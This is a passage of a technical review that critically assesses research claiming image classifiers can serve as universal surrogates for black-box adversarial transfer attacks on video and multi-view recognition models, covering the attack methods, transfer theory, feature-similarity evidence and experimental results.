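# Image models as universal surrogates for adversarial attacks on video and multi-view systems

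## The claim and the background needed to assess it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have studied these mostly on single photographs, and they noticed early that an image altered to fool one model will often fool another. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, attacked video models with changes worked out entirely on image models. Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, extended the idea to systems that combine several views of an object. Their conclusion called image models "universal surrogates", a claim whose accuracy depends a good deal on what "universal" means.

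### Attacking a model without access to it

Suppose a video site uses a model to label clips by activity, and someone uploads a clip of a child throwing a baseball. An attacker wants this model, called the target, to mislabel the clip without viewers noticing anything.

Researchers keep the change small by setting a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, then ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 16, which both Wei and Naseer use, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116. Much smaller changes can fool a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows an image classifier labeling a panda as a gibbon after a change about the size of the smallest step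 an 8-bit image can record.

How hard this is depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients, which show the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. They can either send the target many queries and learn from its outputs, or craft the adversarial example on a different model, called the surrogate, and try it on the target. If it works there, the example has transferred. The baseball attacker who has no video model and downloads a free photo classifier is using an image surrogate, whereas an action-recognition model would be a video surrogate.

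Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network for small colour photographs to resist attack. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) list targeted transfer among the field's unsolved problems. Wei and Naseer both worked on untargeted attacks, which are easier.

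### One step or many

Four attacks, all designed for photographs, recur throughout this literature. The oldest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the model's loss L (its measure of error) once, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

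Here y is the correct label. Each pixel changes very little, but there are many pixels, and the effects of their changes all go in the same direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has gone too far (the operation written Π):

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

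Mądry and colleagues argued that this attack is about the best possible using gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark.

That argument concerns white-box attacks, though. On a black-box target, many steps can do worse than one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain this as overfitting: a long series of greedy steps ends at a perturbation that suits the quirks of the surrogate, much as a student can memorise one teacher's past papers. Their remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients, g, and to step in the direction of that total:

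$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

The factor μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. The accumulated direction is steadier, so the attack is less likely to find a perturbation that works only on the surrogate. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem by randomly resizing and padding the image before computing a gradient, so that the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of the image. The main experiments apply this transformation with a probability of one half.

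Xie and colleagues compared these options on 5,000 photographs with ε = 15. They crafted every example on the image classifier Inception-v3, then tested it on that model and six others. The results for Inception-v4, one of the six, show the pattern.

| Attack, crafted on Inception-v3 | Success on Inception-v3 (white-box) | Success on Inception-v4 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 64.6% | 23.5% |
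| Many steps | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| Many steps, input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| Many steps, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| Many steps, momentum and input diversity | 99.9% | 63.9% |

Four of the five attacks do equally well on the surrogate, but their transfer rates range from 15% to 64%. A near-perfect score on the surrogate is therefore poor evidence that an attack will transfer, and a fair comparison between two surrogates has to use the same attack on both. Even the attack that transferred best had a success rate of 14.3% or less on three other models trained partly on adversarial examples.

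### Two ways to keep score

Xie and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the target model classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. They used only photographs that every model had classified correctly, since there is little point in attacking an image that a model already gets wrong. Wei and colleagues did the same with video, choosing one clip per action class from those that all their target models had classified correctly.

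Naseer and colleagues report adversarial accuracy for video, meaning the share of all attacked inputs that the target still gets right. Lower is better for the attacker. The two measures are linked, roughly, by

adversarial accuracy ≈ clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy is the target's score without any attack. (The link is only rough because an attack will now and then turn a wrong answer into a right one.) It follows that adversarial accuracy means little without the clean figure beside it. Two of the targets in Naseer's experiments have clean accuracies of 90.6% and 26.7% on their respective datasets. If an attack brought both down to 13%, it would have overturned about 86% of the correct answers in one case and about half in the other.

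Gu and colleagues define a third term, fooling rate, in two ways. They first define it as the share of images that the target misclassifies, and a few pages later as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. The second definition excludes every example that failed to fool the surrogate, so it can make a weak attack look effective.

### What the targets do with time and viewpoint

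Most of the target video models perform action recognition, which means they assign a short clip one label from a fixed list. The usual datasets are Kinetics-400, with roughly 240,000 clips of 400 human actions, and UCF-101, with 13,320 clips of 101 actions.

Some of the targets are 3D convolutional networks. An ordinary convolutional network slides small filters across an image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge. In the 3D version, the filters also span neighbouring frames, so their output depends on how the pattern changes over time. Some 3D networks are built directly from image models. A well-known design called I3D takes the filters of a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection and "inflates" them by stretching each one along the time axis. Wei and colleagues attacked three later designs. Non-local networks add an operation that connects distant frames,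 SlowFast runs separate pathways for spatial content and fast motion, and the Temporal Pyramid Network combines features at several tempos. All three used 3D versions of ResNet, a standard image architecture. Wei and colleagues trained them from scratch on video, so they shared a design with image models but did not inherit their weights.

Video transformers are another family. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and lets each piece draw information from the others, with weights that depend on how well they match, an operation called attention. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a video transformer that later became one of Naseer's main targets. It cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A clip of eight frames at 224 by 224 pixels yields 1,568 patches, and comparing each with all the others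 takes a lot of computation. In TimeSformer, each patch instead attends first to the patches at the same position in the other frames, and then to the patches in its own frame. This cuts the comparisons per patch from 1,569 to 206. Bertasius and colleagues started from an image transformer already trained on ImageNet, so this target did inherit image weights.

They also trained a version with attention in space only, which could not relate one frame to another inside the network. It scored 76.9% on Kinetics-400, against 78.0% for the full design. On Something-Something-V2, a dataset whose labels depend far more on movement, it scored 36.6% against 59.5%. This suggests that Kinetics-400 is mostly solvable from static cues, the evidence visible in one frame, such as a baseball glove or a pitcher's mound. Something-Something-V2 requires motion cues, which lie in the change between frames. The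 difference matters for nearly every result in this field, because an attack that spoils only static cues could do great damage on Kinetics-400 without affecting anything specific to video.

Multi-view networks combine images from different viewpoints rather than different times. *Multi-view Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Shape Recognition* (Su, Maji and colleagues, 2015) proposed the standard design, known as MVCNN. Software renders a 3D object as a set of flat pictures, commonly twelve, from virtual cameras spaced 30 degrees apart. An image network extracts features from each picture separately. A view-pooling layer then merges the sets of features into one, usually by taking the maximum, and a further network turns the merged set into a label. Because MVCNN is an ordinary image network up to the pooling layer, an image surrogate differs from it much less than from a video network,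 so successful attacks on MVCNN are less surprising.

### How the claim grew

Before 2021, image models played a supporting role in video attacks. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues used them to produce a rough first perturbation, which reduced the number of queries their attack then had to send to the target. Attacks that relied on transfer alone used a video surrogate. Wei and colleagues needed neither queries to the target nor a video surrogate, and to their knowledge they were the first to do without both.

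They had to get round an awkward problem. FGSM and its descendants push a model away from the correct label, but an ImageNet classifier has no label for "catching or throwing baseball". So Wei and colleagues attacked the features instead, the numbers that a network computes in its middle layers on the way to an answer. Their method, Image To Video, takes one frame at a time and searches within the budget for a perturbation δ that makes the frame's features as unlike the originals as possible:

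$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{CosSim}\left(g_l(x^i + \delta),\ g_l(x^i)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here xⁱ is the i-th frame, g_l gives the features at layer l of the image model, and CosSim measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction. The altered frames, put back in order, make up the adversarial clip. In the paper's illustration, a video model labels the baseball clip "abseiling". When the attack used four image models together, its average success rate across six target models was well above 50% on both datasets.

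This procedure treats every frame as a separate photograph, so it ignores motion. Wei and colleagues ended by proposing to build temporal information into image models. In February 2023, Naseer and colleagues did so with temporal prompts, which are small trained inputs that summarise a clip's frames for a frozen image model, one whose original weights are left unchanged. They added these prompts to image transformers that had originally been trained in different ways, and used them to attack TimeSformer, MVCNN and a 3D convolutional network. They concluded from the results that "the attacker does not need specialized architectures" for each kind of data.

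Naseer and colleagues qualify this claim in the same abstract, writing that image models lack temporal cues and that attacks crafted on them therefore transfer less well to video models. The surrogates they recommend are image models with added components, including a layer that compares frames with one another. For Kinetics-400, they trained these components on labelled video using 16 data-centre graphics processors. In their main experiments, the attacker also has the target's training data. This is much more than the photo classifier in the baseball example, and one could reasonably ask whether the resulting surrogate is still an image model.

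Naseer and colleagues use "universal" to describe a kind of surrogate that works against many kinds of target, with a new perturbation for each input. The word can mislead because a "universal perturbation" in this field is a single pattern that fools a model on many different inputs, a property that Gu and colleagues distinguish from transfer between models.

### Three readings of "universal surrogates"

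The most modest version of the claim is that attacks built on some image models transfer to some video models. A few well-run experiments can establish this, but they must show that the target fails much more often than it would under random noise of the same size, and that the attacker did not use the target to build the attack. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) cites Wei's attack in this sense, as a demonstration that image models can serve as surrogates for video models, before pointing out the attack's limits against systems that combine video with language.

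A stronger reading of the claim is that image models work *as well as* specialised surrogates. Naseer's remark that the attacker "does not need" specialised architectures points towards this reading. High success rates cannot establish it, because a video surrogate might have done better still. Testing it requires a direct comparison in which the targets, clips, budget and attack are the same and only the surrogate differs. Wei and colleagues compared their method with attacks crafted on video models, with mixed results, but they used four image models together and only one video model at a time, and the attack methods also differed. Naseer's main tables compare image models with and without temporal prompts, which tests the effect of the prompts. Some researchers have gone back to specialised surrogates. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), for example, uses large pretrained video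 models, also frozen. This doesn't refute parity between image and video surrogates, but it suggests that not everyone takes it for granted.

Read literally, "universal" means that image models work as surrogates for systems that take any kind of input data. No list of successes could prove this, and one clear failure would disprove it. A more charitable reading, that image models work as surrogates for most systems whose input resembles images, can be tested, but the tests must cover a wide range of such systems. So far, most of the evidence comes from attacks on action recognition. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) even describes current attacks on video as attacks on action recognition, though this overlooks the work on video-language models.

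Many newer systems contain a ready-made image encoder, the component that turns pixels into features, and an attacker may choose that encoder, or a closely related one, as the surrogate. In this shared-encoder case, the attacker has white-box access to part of the target, or nearly so. Success is then much less surprising, and it is weak evidence that the same surrogate would work on a system built from other parts.

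## Theory and feature measurements: why transfer from images could work

A photo classifier and a video network trained from scratch share no weights, so an attack that works on both must exploit some other similarity between them. The usual explanation is that if the pixel changes that most increase the surrogate's loss also increase the target's, an attacker can follow the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a measurable quantity.

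### Gradient alignment

For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by roughly δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker has only the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. Suppose for the moment that the budget ε limits the straight-line length of δ, rather than the change to each pixel. The best move on the surrogate is then a step of length ε along ∇ℓ̂, which raises the target's loss by

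$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would have raised it by ε‖∇ℓ‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer. At a cosine of 1, the surrogate is as useful as the target itself. At 0 the attack achieves nothing, and below 0 it makes the target's loss smaller.

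With the per-pixel budget common in video work, the fraction becomes sign(∇ℓ̂) · ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖₁. Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, and they matter most at the pixels the target is most sensitive to. A version in the survey by Gu and colleagues needs no linear approximation. It divides the loss that a transferred perturbation causes by the loss that a white-box perturbation causes.

Two other things affect transfer in this account. A target with large gradients is easy to attack from almost any surrogate. And some surrogates have a loss surface that changes a lot when someone retrains them on a fresh sample of the same data, in which case the attack tends to settle on a peak that exists only in that one copy. (This is the overfitting that momentum and input diversity are meant to reduce.)

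Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's. In the digit test, the surrogate and the target were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, but both learned to tell 8s from 9s. An ImageNet classifier and an action-recognition model differ in task, training data and input shape, so their gradients could be much less aligned.

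### A worked example with two frames

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the target is linear, so that it scores the true class by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The pixels of frame t have weights a + d_t:

$$s = \sum_t (a + d_t)\cdot x_t, \qquad \sum_t d_t = 0$$

The weights a are the same in every frame and pick up static cues. The motion weights d_t sum to zero over the clip, so their contributions cancel when all frames are identical, and they respond only to change between frames.

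A small example has two frames of two pixels each, with a = (1, −1), d₁ = (3, 0) and d₂ = (−3, 0), so the full weights are (4, −1) in the first frame and (−2, −1) in the second. The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. With a perfect image surrogate, one that matches a exactly, the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight in a, whereas an attacker who has all the weights moves each pixel against the sign of its full weight.

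| What the attacker knows | Change to frame 1 | Change to frame 2 | Static part of score | Motion part of score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | (−0.1, +0.1) | (−0.1, +0.1) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| All the weights | (−0.1, +0.1) | (+0.1, +0.1) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The image surrogate delivers half of the white-box effect and leaves the motion part unchanged. Any perturbation that is the same in every frame would do the same to the motion part, however large it is, because the motion weights sum to zero. How much the attacker loses therefore depends on the balance between the motion weights and the static weight a. The image surrogate would be as good as the target if the motion weights were all zero, and would have no effect if a were zero. If this model is right, image surrogates should do well against a model trained on Kinetics-400, where static cues are usually enough, and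 worse against one trained on Something-Something-V2.

Wei's attack works on each frame separately, so in a real clip the perturbation does vary between frames, which can help or hurt the attack. Suppose the attacker who knows only a happens to raise the first pixel of frame 2 instead of lowering it. The total effect doubles to −0.8. The same change in frame 1 would make the total effect +0.4, and the attack would backfire. Without motion information, the attacker can't tell which change helps.

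Naseer and colleagues concede this weakness in their abstract. Wei and colleagues also suspected it when attacks crafted on their image ensemble did worse on Kinetics-400 than those crafted on one video model, a Temporal Pyramid Network.

### What changes in nonlinear models

Real networks build motion features out of static ones, for example by comparing the position of an edge in successive frames, so damage to the edges can spread to the motion features. A unit might multiply the strength of an edge in one frame by its strength in the next. If an attacker who knows nothing about motion weakens the edge by 10% in both frames, the product falls by 19%. The linear example rules this out because it keeps static and motion evidence in separate sums, so it may understate what an image surrogate can do.

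The gradient of a nonlinear model also varies from place to place. A direction that hurts both models at the original clip may stop hurting the target after a few steps. *TRS* (2021), a paper about making groups of models that don't share weaknesses, proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer that takes this into account. In simplified form it reads

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ \ge\ C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

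where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs. C and k depend on the budget, the models' ordinary error rates and their smoothness β, which limits how fast the gradient can change. A linear model has β = 0. As β grows, C falls and k rises, so the bound guarantees less. It probably guarantees nothing for a photo classifier paired with a video network, because a single input on which their gradients disagree is enough to make S small.

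Poorly aligned gradients don't guarantee safety either. *TRS* points out that two models' decision boundaries can run very close together while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere, so the same perturbation can cross both. Only smooth models with orthogonal gradients are certain to transfer poorly. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a similar bound to analyse surrogates trained on adversarial examples. Training with small perturbations improves transfer, but larger ones make it worse again.

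### How similar the features are

Wei and colleagues compared features rather than gradients. They ran 400 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 clips through ImageNet classifiers and video models, averaged each model's intermediate features, and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. They concluded that image and video features are similar "to a certain extent".

The cosines that Wei and colleagues report in their supplement are modest, ranging from 0.07 to 0.38 (angles of 86 to 68 degrees) for the second, third and fourth blocks of three video networks. Even these figures are favourable, because they chose the layer of each image model to maximise the similarity.

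It is also unclear what cosine to expect from unrelated features. Networks like these use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and two lists of numbers that are never negative tend to have a positive cosine whatever they represent. Two long lists drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero have a cosine of about 0.32 after ReLU is applied to both. Real features have other distributions, so this is not the right baseline for Wei's data, but it shows that a cosine of 0.3 is weak evidence of shared features. Averaging is also a problem, because two models could match on the typical clip but differ on most individual clips, and an attacker has to fool the model on an individual clip.

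The same measure can also miss a real similarity. It compares each channel of one network with the same-numbered channel of the other, but the order of channels is arbitrary when networks are trained separately. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extreme case. One network computes features φ(x) and then a score w · φ(x), while a second uses features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw. The two networks give identical scores on every input, so any change to the pixels changes both scores by the same amount. Yet if Q is a rotation, their features may point in completely different directions.

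Wei's attack would work equally well on both of these networks. A rotation preserves angles, so a perturbation that turns one network's features 80 degrees from their original direction does the same in the other. Transfer depends on whether both models' features move when the pixels change, and the cosine between the two models' features is a poor measure of that.

Gupta and colleagues also studied attacks that inject a perturbation directly into a hidden layer, and these mostly failed to transfer. With a random rotation and 2,048 feature dimensions, their formula gives an effect on the second network whose average size is less than 2% of the effect on the first. In ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, they found that pixel attacks transferred, while hidden-layer attacks transferred only occasionally, in the first layer they tried. These results don't count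 against Wei's method, which uses features to choose the perturbation but applies it to the pixels. They also don't strongly support it, because an ImageNet classifier and an action-recognition model do not compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary networks may differ by more than a rotation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not depend on channel order. It measures whether inputs that have similar features in one network also have similar features in another. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) applied CKA to a large set of convolutional image classifiers. The average similarity between networks was 0.45, with every pair between 0.32 and 0.57, and early layers were the most alike. For some attacks, a decision-tree model predicted transfer rates from similarity with over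 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The study included only image models, so it did not measure the similarity between image and video models.

### Whether the features move together

Two more measurements by Wei and colleagues concern how features shift under attack. In one, they crafted adversarial clips on a non-local video network, using an iterated form of FGSM, and recorded the average activation of each of the 2,048 channels in the last layer before the classifier. The activations shifted both in the video network and in an image ResNet-101. A perturbation made on a video model therefore affected an image model, but the attack needs the effect to run from image models to video models. The measurement also compared only clean and attacked clips, so it doesn't show how much random noise of the same size would have shifted the activations.

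The other measurement is consistent with transfer from images to video. Over the image attack's 60 steps, Wei and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features, once in the image model and once in the video model, and calculated the correlation between the two series. Across the four image models, the correlation was close to 1 with the non-local network, 0.92 to 0.99 with SlowFast, and 0.95 to 0.99 with the Temporal Pyramid Network. As the attack pushed the image features further from their starting point, the video features also moved further from theirs.

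Wei and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the attack makes the video features orthogonal to the originals. The correlations are the best of the feature evidence, but they don't establish this, because correlation ignores scale. If the cosine fell from 1 to 0.1 in the image model and only from 1 to 0.97 in the video model, the correlation could still be 1. Any two quantities that decline steadily over the same 60 steps will correlate strongly. The size of the fall in the video model is more useful, but even that doesn't show whether the label changes.

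A possible reason for features to move together comes from the way networks store information. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts therefore can't all be at right angles, and activating one partly activates others. If a layer's activity is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ its direction (of unit length), the reading for concept j is

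$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference. An attacker can make many small changes whose combined interference favours a wrong class. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the training data determine how a network arranges its directions, so networks trained on similar data have similar interference and share weaknesses. In small synthetic models, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike.

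Applied to video, this would predict good transfer where frames resemble ImageNet photographs in their objects, textures and backgrounds. That is plausible for Kinetics-400, which has many static cues. But Stevinson and colleagues did not test image-to-video transfer. They worked with synthetic data and still images, and found only that attacks on image transformers have the structure their theory predicts.

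### From altered features to a wrong label

Moving the features is useful to an attacker only if it lowers the score of the true class. Wei and colleagues argue that it should. Let z be the features of a clean frame at the penultimate layer, z′ the features after the attack, and W_y the classifier's weights for the true class y. The attacked frame's score for that class is W_y · z′. If z and z′ both have unit length, then CosSim(z′, z) = z′ · z. If the weights also point in the same direction as the clean features, so that W_y = cz for some positive number c, then

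$$W_y\cdot z' = c\,(z\cdot z') = c\,\mathrm{CosSim}(z', z)$$

Reducing the cosine then reduces the true class's score in proportion, and at a right angle the score is zero.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about the weights. A correct prediction only requires W_y to fit the features better than the weights of any other class, so the angle between W_y and z can be fairly wide. If W_y has unit length and the cosine between them is 0.8, the score could in principle still be 0.6 after the attack has turned the features by a right angle. If the original cosine was 0.6, the score could rise to 0.8. Such outcomes are unlikely when there are thousands of dimensions, because most directions at right angles to z are also nearly at right angles to W_y. The score would typically be near zero, as Wei and colleagues suppose, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

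Ordinary networks also don't give their features unit length, so if the cosine halves while the features double in length, the score under perfect alignment stays the same. Lowering the true class's score isn't enough to change the label unless another class ends up with a higher score.

The largest gap is that the attack doesn't use the penultimate layer. Wei and colleagues tried four depths in each image model and got the best results from the middle layers, where there is no W_y and many nonlinear operations remain between the features and the score. The derivation also covers only the image model's own classes, so a further argument is needed to connect it to action labels in a different network. It gives a reason to try minimising the cosine, but experiments have to show whether this works.

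Klause and Bunzel found image networks most alike in their early layers, so if similarity were all that mattered, the shallowest layer should have produced the best attack. The middle layers may have succeeded because they offer a compromise between early and deep features. Early features, such as edges, are common to most networks, but the later layers may be able to tolerate some damage to them. Deep features have more influence on the label but are more specific to one network and its task.

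### Gradient mismatch after fine-tuning

Wei's argument assumes that two separately trained models resemble each other. *From Pretrain to Pain* examines how far gradients diverge between models known to be related. The surrogate is a publicly downloadable pretrained video model, called the backbone, and the target is a model that a developer has built on it.

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the backbone, which has m blocks f₁ to f_m. Each block then computes f_i + h_i, where h_i is the change that fine-tuning made. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of the derivatives of its blocks. The theorem describes the difference between the perturbation update that an attacker would compute on the target, Δδ_τ, and the one computed on the surrogate, Δδ_s:

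$$\Delta\delta_\tau - \Delta\delta_s \ \leftarrow\ \nabla L\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(\nabla f_i + \nabla h_i) - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\right)$$

With two blocks, the bracket expands to ∇f₂∇h₁ + ∇h₂∇f₁ + ∇h₂∇h₁. Every term contains at least one of the developer's changes, so the mismatch disappears if the developer changes nothing. With more blocks there are more such terms, and many small changes can add up to a large mismatch.

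In the other case, the developer freezes the backbone and trains a new output stage, or head, on top. The difference is then ∇L · ∇h_g(z) · ∇f(x), where z is the backbone's output and h_g is the change in the head. The attacker can compute the last factor, the derivative of the frozen backbone, exactly, and so knows how every pixel affects the features. The attacker doesn't know how the head uses those features, but this is the only unknown, which is the formal reason why the shared-encoder case is so favourable.

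The theorem is an application of the chain rule. It shows where the mismatch arises but doesn't bound its size or predict a success rate. It also treats ∇L, the gradient of the loss at the output, as the same for both models, although their outputs will generally differ. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each step, so a mismatch affects the update only at pixels where it flips the sign.

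The theorem is of little use for comparing a photo classifier with a 3D network trained from scratch. One could define h_i as whatever turns a block of the classifier into a block of the 3D network, but h_i would then be as large as the block itself, and the theorem would show only that different models have different gradients. TimeSformer is an intermediate case because it was initialized with weights from an image transformer. An attacker who used that transformer would have something close to a backbone that the developer later fine-tuned.

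### The term that needs the target

Several newer results bound transfer, but the bounds guarantee little when the surrogate and target differ greatly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) bounds the target's loss, defined so that lower is better for the attacker, by the sum of the surrogate's loss, a measure of how sharply that loss varies near the adversarial example, and the largest gap between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a comparable bound for collections of surrogates and targets. An attacker can reduce the first two terms using the surrogate alone, which supports using flat solutions and varied surrogates. The third term also depends on the target. If it is large, as it may well be between photographs and video, the attack can fail completely without violating the bound.

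Work from 2026 on models that combine images and language has the same limitation. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that one way of matching local image features beats a simpler one after a single step, but the proof assumes that the unseen target's gradients favour that method. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) states that a high CKA score doesn't establish that a surrogate approximates the target well enough for the paper's bound to apply.

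Attacks don't automatically transfer between systems that share a component. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests systems that use the same classifier or language model but differ in the part before it, such as the visual encoder. Attacks transferred strongly between these systems only when their encoders were sensitive to the same changes in the input.

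## Black-box tests on action-recognition models

Wei and colleagues attacked six video models using only four image classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, SqueezeNet 1.1, VGG-16 and ResNet-101). The targets were the non-local network, SlowFast and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), each in two versions, one based on a 3D ResNet-50 and the other on a 3D ResNet-101. Their clean accuracies were 75% to 80% on Kinetics-400 and 81% to 90% on UCF-101, which was respectable in 2021.

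The test sets had one clip per action, 400 from Kinetics-400 and 101 from UCF-101, so each UCF-101 clip accounts for about one percentage point of the results on that dataset. The attack was untargeted, with ε = 16. The ensemble version perturbed each frame to reduce the sum of four cosine similarities, one for each image model.

The ensemble's success rate averaged 65.68% on UCF-101 and 77.88% on Kinetics-400. Rates for individual targets ranged from 52% to 76% on UCF-101 and from 65% to 88% on Kinetics-400. The table shows averages over the six targets, alongside those for Dispersion Reduction, an older attack that makes an image's features more uniform.

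| Surrogate | Image-to-video, UCF-101 | Image-to-video, Kinetics-400 | Dispersion Reduction, UCF-101 | Dispersion Reduction, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 55.3% | 17.3% | 27.5% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 54.3% | 14.2% | 28.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.7% | 58.2% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 20.3% | 41.4% |
| All four | 65.7% | 77.9% | – | – |

Wei and colleagues did not test random noise. Dispersion Reduction, the closest thing to a control, used the same surrogates and limited pixel changes to the same maximum of 16, but it did much worse. The size of the changes alone therefore does not explain the image-to-video attack's success.

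Both attacks did better on Kinetics-400 than on UCF-101. This is a little surprising, because Wei and colleagues believe that Kinetics-400 contains more motion, and an attack that can't account for motion should do worse there. But the Kinetics-400 models choose among 400 labels rather than 101 and are less accurate even without an attack, so their correct answers are probably easier for any attack to change. Comparing the two datasets therefore can't show whether motion protects a target.

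The attacker also had slightly more information than the set-up suggests, because Wei and colleagues chose the step size, the number of steps and the layer to attack by measuring success on the Kinetics-400 target models. They settled on the second of four candidate depths in ResNet-101 and SqueezeNet, and the third in AlexNet and VGG-16. A real attacker with no feedback from the target would have to guess these settings or tune them on another video model. The UCF-101 targets don't provide an independent check, since they are fine-tuned versions of the Kinetics-400 models. It is unknown how much this tuning inflated the results. The choice of layer carried over to later attacks, but those had the same target architectures.

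### Why the choice of image model matters so much

On UCF-101, attacks using ResNet-101 as the surrogate succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with about 36% for VGG-16. Combining models had a far smaller benefit. Adding the other three surrogates to ResNet-101 raised the average success rate by less than four points on either dataset, and against the larger TPN it lowered the rate on both. Success therefore depended heavily on which image model was used, which the general term "image models" obscures.

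Wei and colleagues suggest that ResNet-101 did best because its features resemble those of the 3D ResNet-101 inside some of the targets. If so, its lead over the other surrogates should be largest on the targets with 101 layers. On UCF-101, its lead over the average of the other three was 26 points for those targets and 20 for the 50-layer ones. On Kinetics-400, the leads were 20 and 18. These differences weakly support an effect of matching depth, but all six targets are ResNets of some kind, so ResNet-101's lead may also reflect a more general similarity in architecture. Accuracy at classifying photos is a less promising explanation, because VGG-16 is much more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet but did worse against these video models.

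Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, later ran the original image-to-video attack with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. Its success rate was 81.7% on Kinetics-400, against about 69% for ResNet-101 on the four non-local and SlowFast targets, so the best single surrogate was not a ResNet. The published percentages for DenseNet-121 fit an average over those four targets, but not over all six.

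Like ResNet and all the targets, though, DenseNet has shortcuts that pass the output of earlier layers directly to later ones. AlexNet, VGG-16 and SqueezeNet 1.1 have none. The two surrogates with shortcuts transferred best, so architectural similarity between surrogate and target could still explain the results. But five image models are too few to establish the cause, and nobody in these tests varied the shortcuts while holding everything else fixed.

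### The TPN-101 exception

Wei and colleagues also compared their image ensemble with ten existing attacks crafted on video models. They ran each attack using the 101-layer version of each of the three architectures as the surrogate, and averaged its success over the four targets with a different architecture.

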